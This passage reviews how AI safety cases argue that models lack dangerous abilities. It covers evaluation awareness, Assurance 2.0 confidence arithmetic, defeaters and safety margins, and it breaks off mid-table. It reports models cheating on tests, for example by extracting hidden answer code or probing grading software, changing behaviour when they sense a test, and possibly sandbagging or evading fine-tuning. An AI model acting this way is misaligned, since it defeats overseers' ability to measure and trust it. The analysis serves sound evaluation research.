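Measuring whether a model can recognise a test is easier than finding out what it does with that knowledge. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

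The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and within each of the three big companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. But the models may have been responding partly to style. When Li and colleagues compared records of real use written by different models, which model wrote the record explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, and Claude's records generally looked the most like real use. They partly corrected for this. The scores also measure how well the models can tell tests from real use when asked directly, not how often they consider whether they are being tested during a task.

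Researchers can read a model's chain of thought for signs that it recognises it is being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its scheming runs. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which expressed this awareness 20% of the time early in training and 80% later. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend.

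A low rate of stated test awareness may only mean that the model noticed the test and didn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives results for six open models on prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, which could mean that the models didn't recognise the test or that they recognised it without saying so. Anthropic saw less stated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 than in the previous model, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But other analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's awareness was significant and "not always verbalized".

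Anthropic has since begun using interpretability tools to look inside the model. An investigator uses them to review each record of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the records reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The audits test conduct and not dangerous capabilities, so the 43% isn't a rate of sandbagging. The objection is still fair, because a reviewer can't tell from that figure how far to adjust any result.

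Giving a model the same task with and without a sign that it is a test can show how much the sign changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding a line at the top of the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The task offered a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, an evaluator who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut without the line. Comparing scores on a dangerous capability test in the same way would provide useful evidence for a safety case.

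### Cheating and the three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating is the only one of the three problems that evaluators regularly observe directly. The AI Security Institute checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks and found that all of them cheated without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the grading software. The true rates may be higher, because an automated monitor did the checking. Asking the models didn't help much, since they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

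In June 2026, METR could not get a usable estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated (METR, 2026). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

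| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats can change its measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts a two-day task ten times, solving it properly in four runs, failing in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

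The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's usual rule, and it supports the claim that Sol, when it keeps to the rules, is about as capable as models already in use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol's score roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6. The figure doesn't support the claim that Sol is unable to do longer tasks. When a model copies the answer, nobody finds out whether it could have solved the problem, so scoring the run as a failure treats missing information as evidence of inability. A developer who wanted a low score could therefore benefit from a model that cheats.

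Discarding the runs avoids this, but it wrongly assumes that the tasks on which Sol cheated were otherwise like the rest. They included several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model, and METR was left with no data for those. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, which is too wide to support any useful claim about safety.

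The figure of over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would support a claim that Sol can get a high mark by any available means. That ability matters for some risks, because criminals don't care about the rules and breaking into grading software takes some hacking ability. But most real projects don't come with a hidden answer, so the figure is weak evidence that Sol could carry out seven weeks of research. It is also a long extrapolation, since only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

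If a safety case claimed that the model was below a threshold of 30 hours, a careful reviewer would have to reject the claim under all three rules. Counting cheating as failure gives the most favourable estimate, 11.3 hours, which is well below the threshold, but the interval around it reaches 40 hours.

METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which meant assuming that progress had been steady. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did not support it. By contrast, when METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk in an earlier report, it could also give a time horizon of 2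 hours 42 minutes, with an upper limit of 350 minutes.

### The circularity

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because it expected OpenAI to notice any worse tendencies too. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. If that is right, a clean record is not good evidence.

A model might fail any test on purpose, so to conclude from a failed test that a model can't hack, a developer has to show that it wasn't sandbagging. The obvious way is to show that it can't sandbag, for example because it doesn't understand its situation well enough to know when it should. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* includes an argument of this kind, which infers from tests that a model lacks the awareness and reasoning that scheming requires. But this argument also relies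 on failed tests, and a model able to sandbag could fail those on purpose too.

Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model might have hidden it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can sandbag undetected, and that a test would reveal this ability 90% of the time if the model tried its best. If every model with the ability would try, failing the test lowers the chance to 2.4%. If half of them would hide it, the test reveals it only 45% of the time, and failing lowers the chance to 12%. If all of them would hide it, the chance stays at 20%. The developer therefore needs to know how likely a capable model is to hide its ability, even though the test was meant to make that unnecessary.

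Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to address the possibility that a model isn't trying during a test in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They built five tests of whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven of whether it can reason about itself and its surroundings and use its conclusions. They regard both abilities as prerequisites for successful scheming, so a model that fails the tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the frontier models they tested in 2025 showed concerning levels of either ability.

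Testing for situational awareness helps if hiding that ability is harder than passing the tests. To hide it, a model would have to recognize the test, work out that a low score was in its interest, and produce believable mistakes, all before any earlier model had shown even a clumsy version of these abilities. Goemans and colleagues similarly think a scheming model could evade fine-tuning only after a sudden, large jump in capability, and they suggest looking for such jumps by tracking performance across a family of models. Because a model that can sandbag could also sandbag these tests, they are useful only if testing starts with models too weak to do so and is frequent enough that the ability can't develop unnoticed between tests.

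It was plausible to argue that the models of 2025 couldn't sandbag without being detected. That argument fails for any model that has underperformed undetected in a test, as Astra did when OpenAI pushed it to, because a success proves the ability. A developer can still argue that Astra has no inclination to sandbag, but this is a claim about its alignment, which the inability argument didn't need. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune the model on good demonstrations of the dangerous task and report the score it reaches. This requires no view of the model's motives, only the assumption that it can't resist the training, but it works only for tasks that somebody can already demonstrate well.

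## Defeaters and how much confidence the argument earns

A developer can include the doubts about its scenarios, test tasks, elicitation and sandbagging in the safety case as defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Few of these doubts are ever fully resolved, so someone has to judge how much confidence the argument deserves while some remain.

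### Three ways to attack a claim

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice find vulnerabilities in a water company's software. The evidence is that the model solved only 9 of 40 hacking puzzles. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, and a reviewer could raise any of them here.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as a report that a novice has already found a vulnerability of this sort with the model's help. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. The reviewer might discover that the grading program rejected correct answers and that the model actually solved 20 puzzles. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support the claim. Perhaps the model did solve only 9 puzzles, but all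 40 were about websites, while the company's pumps run on industrial controllers.

Each kind of defeater needs a different repair. If the claim is false, the developer has to withdraw it or change the model. If the grader was faulty, the developer can fix it and run the test again. Rerunning the test doesn't address an undercutting defeater, and most objections to inability arguments are of this kind. For example, a badly prepared model's score can accurately record its performance on the test and still be poor evidence of what the model can do.

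The idea of measuring confidence by defeaters comes from eliminative argumentation. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, proposed it for assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, a later talk by Goodenough (2015), described confidence as an "absence of doubt" that increases as people eliminate doubts. One way to report the result is a count, such as 18|20 for an argument with 18 of its 20 defeaters resolved. But *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much confidence should rise with each resolved defeater. The count also favors teams that think of fewer doubts, since a team that thinks of only two and resolves both gets a perfect 2|2.

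*Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the severity of the defeaters as well as their number. Barrett and colleagues later applied the method it introduced, also called Assurance 2.0, to the cyber template. In this method, safety case writers first build the positive argument, checking that each step is logically valid and that the underlying evidence is weighty enough. They then search for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, they record the doubts that remain and decide whether the risk from them is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who created the method, call its goal "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

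### Defeaters and limitations paragraphs

Most evaluation reports already have a paragraph on limitations. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that ARC had tested earlier versions of the model and could not fine-tune them. The disclosure was honest, but it did not change any of the report's conclusions, and a reader could finish the report without knowing which of OpenAI's claims these limitations affected.

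Under Assurance 2.0, the same doubt would attach to a particular claim, such as that the released model can't replicate by itself. Until somebody resolved the doubt, that claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, would count as unsupported. OpenAI could have refuted the defeater by having ARC fine-tune the final model and test it again. If the fine-tuned model had replicated, the defeater would have stood, and OpenAI would have had to change the model or the argument. A minor doubt could also have gone on the list of residual risks, but someone would have had to assess and explicitly accept that risk.

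The answer to a defeater can be a small safety case with its own claims and evidence. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* recommends keeping these answers in the documentation for later developers and assessors. This would be useful for frontier models, because a doubt the developer dismissed for one model may be justified for the next.

Safety case authors can also abuse the format. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably objections that authors include because they are easy to refute. The paper proposes recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how severe its effect would be, especially when the authors dismiss it, so that a reviewer can check the dismissal.

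### The defeaters in the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues took their notion of a defeater from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a set of templates mainly for driverless vehicles. Their own template has eight numbered defeaters. They propose at least a partial response to six and leave two open.

| Defeater | Claim in doubt | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of attack does harm before monitoring catches it | The model poses no risk of novel attacks | None |
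| The developer has strong incentives not to withdraw the model | The model poses no risk of novel attacks | None |
| Governments keep some attack methods secret | The developer chose the right risk models | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Evaluators choose tasks that the model does badly | The test tasks are adequate | Outside validation, or a recognised task standard |
| Combined scores miss part of what the model can do | The test tasks are adequate | Outside validation, or a recognised task standard |
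| People don't disclose the enhancements they have found | The evaluators elicited enough | Cautious thresholds |
| Attackers have better training data than the evaluators | The evaluators elicited enough | Cautious thresholds |
| A sudden jump in capability lets a scheming model evade fine-tuning | The model isn't sandbagging | Track the trend across the model family |

Goemans and colleagues consider the last response incomplete. They also leave unresolved the problem that fine-tuning can fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor demonstrations, and say a comprehensive safety case would have to address it.

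Both defeaters without a response threaten the part of the template that relies on monitoring and withdrawal, which capability tests can't support. The developer's evidence for that part includes a written emergency protocol. A successful drill would show that staff know how to take the model offline, but not that executives would give the order if it meant losing their main product. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions, which seems to address this problem better than more drills would.

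The proposed responses vary in strength. A reviewer can check whether outsiders have validated the tasks. "Cautious thresholds" is closer to a promise, because the template has no figure for how cautious they should be. Working with the authorities may help with secret attack methods, but the developer might be unable to tell other reviewers what it learned.

The paper lists no defeaters for some of the argument's weakest claims, such as the unsupported assumption that every attack is either conventional or novel. A published technique that nobody has yet used is a rebutting defeater to that assumption. The paper does call for more systematic work on defeaters, including ranking them by importance.

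### How small doubts add up

An inability argument holds only if all of its main claims are true. Suppose experts are 95% confident in each of five claims: the scenarios cover the routes to harm, the tasks represent the real activity, the evaluators elicited the model's full ability, the model wasn't sandbagging, and it will stay incapable until the next review.

If the five claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Claims about one model and one team are unlikely to be independent, but confidence in the whole argument is still between 75% and 95%. In 100 such safety cases, each claim would be false in 5. If no two claims are false in the same case, 25 cases have a false claim and 75 have none. If all five claims are false in the same 5 cases, the other 95 have none.

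| Confidence in each of five claims | All five true, if independent | All five true, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 90% | 59% | 50% |

Assurance 2.0 includes both calculations. The first is the product method and the second, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, is the sum-of-doubts method. (Barrett and colleagues write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent. It is exact only when no two of the claims can be false together. As a lower bound, it holds in every case.)

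Barrett and colleagues tried both on a small piece of a cyber safety case, which they had expanded from the template's branch on novel attacks. The main claim was that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. It rested on three smaller claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five, and the model goes offline within one more. Each of these had its own evidence and a side-claim about how far to trust that evidence. Another side-claim was that the three activities follow each other without delay.

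Barrett and colleagues invented values between 60% and 90% for these seven probabilities. The product method gave 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts method gave a negative lower bound, which they rounded up to zero.

They then calculated that 95% confidence in this one small claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. They expected this to be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the parts, and a complete safety case has many more than seven. They also noted that 95% might be far too low where the possible harm is very serious.

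Under this arithmetic, every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers the total, so a developer who spells out a hidden assumption ends up with a lower figure than one who leaves it hidden, even though the more explicit argument is better. Assurance 2.0 lets developers adjust the result by hand to compensate, but then the result partly depends on how generous they feel.

The calculation also assumes that every step of the argument has to hold. When two separate arguments support the same claim, only one of them has to hold. If each gives 90% confidence and they fail for unrelated reasons, both fail only 1% of the time. A developer might, for example, test a model on hacking puzzles and also run an uplift study with human participants. The gain in confidence would be much smaller if both studies used the same scaffolding, because a fault in it could spoil both. Barrett and colleagues suggest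 diverse arguments of this kind as a possible solution but leave the idea to future work.

### Where the numbers come from

The inputs to these formulas are mostly judgements, because there are no tables of failure rates for claims such as that a company will shut down its own model within a day. Developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, whereas companies in older industries build a system to a specification and can analyse its known ways of failing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference moves safety arguments away from deduction and towards statistical inference.

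Confidence in a claim can also be high because of what people believed before they saw the evidence, so Assurance 2.0 compares confidence before and after the evidence arrives. Suppose a test reveals a dangerous ability 90% of the time if the model has it. If experts were 80% sure beforehand that a model lacked the ability, a test that doesn't find it raises their confidence to 97.6%, a gain of almost 18 points. If they were already 99% sure, the same result raises it to 99.9%, a gain of less than one point. The second figure is higher, but almost all of it comes from what the experts believed before the test, so it gives a reviewer who disagreed with them little reason to change their mind.

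To get probabilities that others could reproduce, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts usually give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no time to recruit experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The panel stopped once its estimates were close enough, or after five rounds. Instances whose answers stayed steady between rounds counted for more in the final average.

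In a first test on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Over ten runs, its estimates averaged between 62% and 73% for seven of the defeaters and 19% for the eighth, a scheming model that evades fine-tuning.

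The ten runs agreed closely, and Barrett and colleagues count this in the method's favour. The agreement shows that the method is reproducible, but a panel made of one model can repeat the same mistake every time. Good calibration is also weak evidence that the forecasts are useful. If 40% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans did, and its answers for seven quite different defeaters fell within 11 points of each other, so it may not have distinguished them very well.

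The meaning of some figures is also unclear. The panel gave 67% to the defeater that developers have incentives against shutting a model down. Developers almost certainly have such incentives, but the safety case depends on whether those incentives would keep them from shutting a model down in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues could check answers to the Metaculus questions against outcomes, but nobody can check the panel's answers about defeaters this way. Barrett and colleagues do say that the figures describe the template before anyone has worked on the defeaters, and that for now they would expect human experts to run such a panel, perhaps with help from AI.

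People who write safety cases tend to distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that the qualitative information in a safety case could be reduced to single numbers. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that several proposed methods could give implausible results, and that their inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

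Barrett and colleagues similarly concluded that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument but shouldn't serve as an absolute measure of confidence, as the creators of Assurance 2.0 had already said. In the seven-day example, refuting the doubt about detection raised confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about shutdown under pressure raised it only to 20%. Both totals are meaningless because the inputs were invented, but comparing them suggests which doubt a safety team might address first. Even that ranking depends on the inputs, which included an assumed 25-point improvement in the relevant probability from refuting the first doubt and a 10-point improvement from refuting the second.

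They also propose that a team start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the largest changes, and rank the rest by how likely they are to hold, how much they matter and how much effort they need. This order is sensible even without the numbers. Otherwise, a team could waste a month improving the scaffolding for its hacking puzzles before a reviewer shows that it chose the wrong puzzles.

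### Doubt about the argument and the risk of catastrophe

If confidence in an argument is 77%, there is a 23% chance that at least one of its claims is false. That is different from a 23% chance that the model causes a catastrophe, because even if a claim is false, the model might be harmless, or nobody capable of misusing it might try.

Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have come true 19 times out of 20, people can be 95% confident in the next one. The other 5% covers all days that aren't sunny, most of which are cloudy or wet rather than disastrous.

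To compare an argument with the example limit that Clymer and colleagues give, a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, a developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be if the argument failed:

P(catastrophe) = P(argument fails) × P(catastrophe if it fails) + P(argument holds) × P(catastrophe if it holds)

If the risk of catastrophe is negligible when the argument holds, the total risk depends on what happens when it fails. An argument that needs five independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, fails 23% of the time. The total risk then stays below 0.1% only if failure leads to catastrophe less than about 0.44% of the time. With 99% confidence in each claim, the argument fails 5% of the time and that limit rises to about 2%. A developer who doesn't know what would follow from a failure, and so assumes it would always lead to catastrophe, needs 99.9% confidence in the whole argument,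 or about 99.98% in each claim.

A developer with only modest confidence in an inability argument can still meet a strict risk threshold, but only if something else keeps the risk low when the argument fails. This could be monitoring, a shortage of capable attackers, or safeguards that the inability argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The developer would have to argue for these separately.

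A developer also chooses how much to claim. It can claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, or that the probability of misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated limit. The second claim is weaker and easier to be confident in, and it requires the developer to define "unacceptable". Barrett and colleagues think this approach is worth trying, although it requires numbers, which Goemans and colleagues deliberately left out.

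Novel attacks are a problem for either kind of claim. If doubt remains about the monitoring meant to catch them, Assurance 2.0 requires the authors to assess the risk from that doubt, which means estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues found no good solution to this. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, by showing that society could withstand such an attack.

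### Whether open doubts should stop development

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Development would have to stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

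Barnett and Thiergart also think that many of the assumptions can't be justified well at present. The hardest ones to justify concern models that don't exist yet. Developers who test during training hope to see warning signs, such as basic hacking skills, early enough to stop before a fully dangerous ability appears. This assumes that the warning signs come first and leave enough time to act, but Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one. If regulators applied the rule strictly today, it would probably halt much of the frontier development that relies on these evaluations.

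Goemans and colleagues expect that "even these imperfect safety cases serve to increase the level of rigour" in decisions about development and release. Without a safety case, the developer would still base its decisions on the same assumptions, but nobody would examine them.

The two positions are partly compatible. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to keep running evaluations even when the assumptions behind them can't be justified, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a model is safe. Goemans and colleagues never say that a developer may release a model while serious defeaters remain open. They disagree about what an unfinished argument is good for. Such an argument is worth having if it mainly exposes gaps, but it may be worse than having no argument if it gives executives false assurance.

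Barnett and Thiergart are right that an inability argument with an unjustified assumption doesn't establish that the model is safe. Under Assurance 2.0, the argument's top-level claim would also count as unsupported. But whether development should then stop also depends on how bad the harm could be and what other protection exists. A missing justification matters much less for a small model that resembles ones already in public use than for the most capable model in the world.

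The halting rule also gives a developer a reason to declare as few assumptions as possible, since each one it declares could stop its work. Outside experts would therefore need the power to add assumptions to the list as well as judge those already on it. They would also have to consider the assumptions together, since seven assumptions that are each 95% likely to hold might have only a 70% chance of all holding.

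### Confirmation bias and the opposing case

The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that safety cases often leave out important considerations and that evaluators may not notice the gaps. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for a conclusion they have already chosen.

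In an inability argument, this bias can look like high standards, because a team that picks very hard tasks seems to be testing the model severely, even though the model's failure proves little. In a checklist of possible defeaters, Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer that notices its proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one. They also warn against circular evidence, such as an evaluation whose designers assumed from the start that AI systems lack the ability being tested.

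Their remedy is to let the developer argue for safety as strongly as it can and have other people argue against it. The developer's own team would first imagine that the safety case had failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Colleagues who had not worked on the case, and then outside organisations, would look for more defeaters. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. One reviewer attributed this partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

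Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend a risk case, in which the outsiders write a complete argument that the system is dangerous. They would like the two sides to argue over several rounds, with discussion in person, as in the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration. They also suggest that regulators fund red teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

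Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' opposite biases to cancel out, or at least largely correct each other, as those of prosecution and defence do in court. But if both sides learned the same evaluation methods and read the same papers, they may overlook the same things. If neither side knew about a better way to prompt a model, for example, neither would list it as a defeater. Outsiders also depend on the developer for access. To show that a model can do something the developer says it can't, they need to fine-tune it and run it without its safeguards, and extra funding doesn't help if the developer refuses.

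## Safety margins, and what is argued once a model passes the tests

An inability argument can become false while the model is in use, even if every reviewer accepts it. Somebody may publish better scaffolding, connect the model to a new tool, or fine-tune it on examples the evaluators didn't have. The argument therefore covers only the deployment window. Clymer and colleagues write that if the developer wants to extend the window, the system has to be assessed again, much as companies in other industries have to renew their safety certificates.

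### How an inability claim expires

A model can also become more dangerous without any engineering, because it learns from the text in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might look safe because it narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task, yet learn enough from a prompt to succeed. An attacker might only have to paste in a manual for the target's software.

Developers also keep changing their models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reports that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release.

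A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, so it has to rely entirely on how far the model is from having the dangerous ability. It also can't end the deployment window, because people will keep their copies and combine them with scaffolding that nobody has invented yet.

### Measuring the margin

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring a model's safety margin with component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task. Suppose evaluators arrange five hacking tasks by difficulty: explaining a known flaw, exploiting a flaw already located, finding and exploiting one in a small program, taking over an undefended network, and taking over a defended one. If the model can do only the first two, its safety margin is the difference in difficulty between exploiting a located flaw and taking over a defended network. Evaluators who set only the hardest task would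 not learn how far the model was from completing it.

Difficulty has no natural unit, so the simplest choice is to measure the margin in test scores. If the threshold is 15 of 40 challenges, a model that solves 9 has a margin of 15 percentage points. METR's work on GPT-4 raised its score by 8 points, which is within that margin, but Project Naptime's scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points. Those were different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single improvement in scaffolding can exceed a margin that looks comfortable.

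Evaluators can also measure how far a model gets through a long task. AISI built a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Since the three successful runs completed all 32 steps, the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than an average run by Opus 4.6. The steps are probably not equally hard, and a model that gets past one obstacle may complete the rest easily, so someone who saw Opus 4.6 stop halfway could easily have overestimated its safety margin.

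A third unit is the time a skilled person would need. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. Let h be that length, H the length of the dangerous task, and D the number of months in which h doubles as new models appear. The time until a model reaches H is then

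D × log₂(H / h)

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which is 75 times as long as 16 minutes, or about 6.2 doublings. Those doublings would take about 50 months at AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months per doubling, and about 29 months at its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. The revision shortened the forecast by 21 months, although Sonnet 4.5's capabilities had not changed.

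Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones two months after that second estimate. This doesn't refute the trend by itself, because the model had 40 times as many tokens and succeeded in only 30% of attempts, not 80%. But attackers don't have to keep to the evaluators' token limit, and many would accept a 30% success rate. With five independent attempts, their chance of at least one success is 83%. A developer using a time margin in a safety case should measure it with the token budget an attacker could use and the success rate an attacker would accept.

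A small margin also makes every other weakness in the argument more serious. When the AI Security Institute introduced the cyber template, it wrote that as results approach a danger threshold, "our confidence in this inability argument should decrease". It becomes less certain that the tests capture the model's real ability, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model isn't sandbagging. The same doubts apply to a weak model, but they have to be very large to change the conclusion. If a score might be 10 points too low, a model that scores 40 points below the threshold is still below it, while one that scores 5 points below may be above it.

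### Forecasting the next model from early signs

A safety margin describes a model that already exists. Developers also want to know whether their next model will be dangerous before they finish training it, so they look for precursor abilities. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes that scaling can continue until the next test.

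Barnett and Thiergart set out the conditions for this to work. The precursor has to be necessary for the dangerous ability. The tests have to detect the precursor, which again raises the problems of proxy tasks and elicitation. And the gap between the two abilities has to be wide enough for a test to fall inside it.

Suppose a developer tests a model each time its effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation, grows fourfold. The model passes its safety check at 1 unit. The precursor appears at 1.2 units and the dangerous ability at 3.6, but the next test is at 4, so the developer discovers both at once and gets no warning, despite the threefold gap between them. Testing at every doubling would have revealed the precursor at 2 units.

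More frequent tests don't help if the precursor ability and the dangerous ability arrive together. Barnett and Thiergart think this could happen if a third factor produces both and the precursor doesn't cause the dangerous ability. A general improvement in planning might be such a factor. As a partial remedy for sudden jumps, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* proposes that if a new architecture carries a model past the planned interval, evaluators test additional versions with different amounts of computation to fill in the gap.

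The forecaster also has to track everything that improves models, including data and training methods. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could do this, since they know what they changed. They are more doubtful about the forecasts. People learn to trust a forecasting method from its track record, and there may not be many generations of models to test it on before one is dangerous.

A failed forecast matters less for misuse than for misalignment, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in the finished model can still decide not to release it. A developer could lose control of a misaligned model just by training it and using it inside the company.

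### The prediction that inability arguments would fail

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops tests of safeguards, told a reporter that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains why he and others were worried. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the Lab-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

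Shlegeris was about right for one developer, OpenAI, and one threshold, its High level for cyber capability. That level covers models that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Before any model had reached it, OpenAI began planning as though each new one could. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. This doesn't prove that the model has the ability, but it means OpenAI was no longer relying on the claim that the model lacked it.

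OpenAI then applied the inability argument to the next threshold, Critical. It assessed models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as below Critical and kept making that claim until August 2026. METR also argued in June that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Inability arguments therefore failed first where models were improving fastest, rather than everywhere within a year, much as Clymer and colleagues implied when they rated the argument weak on scalability.

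### The cyber results of 2026

AISI's published results on its simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, show how quickly the margin disappeared. The table gives the models' results on three of these ranges.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|---|
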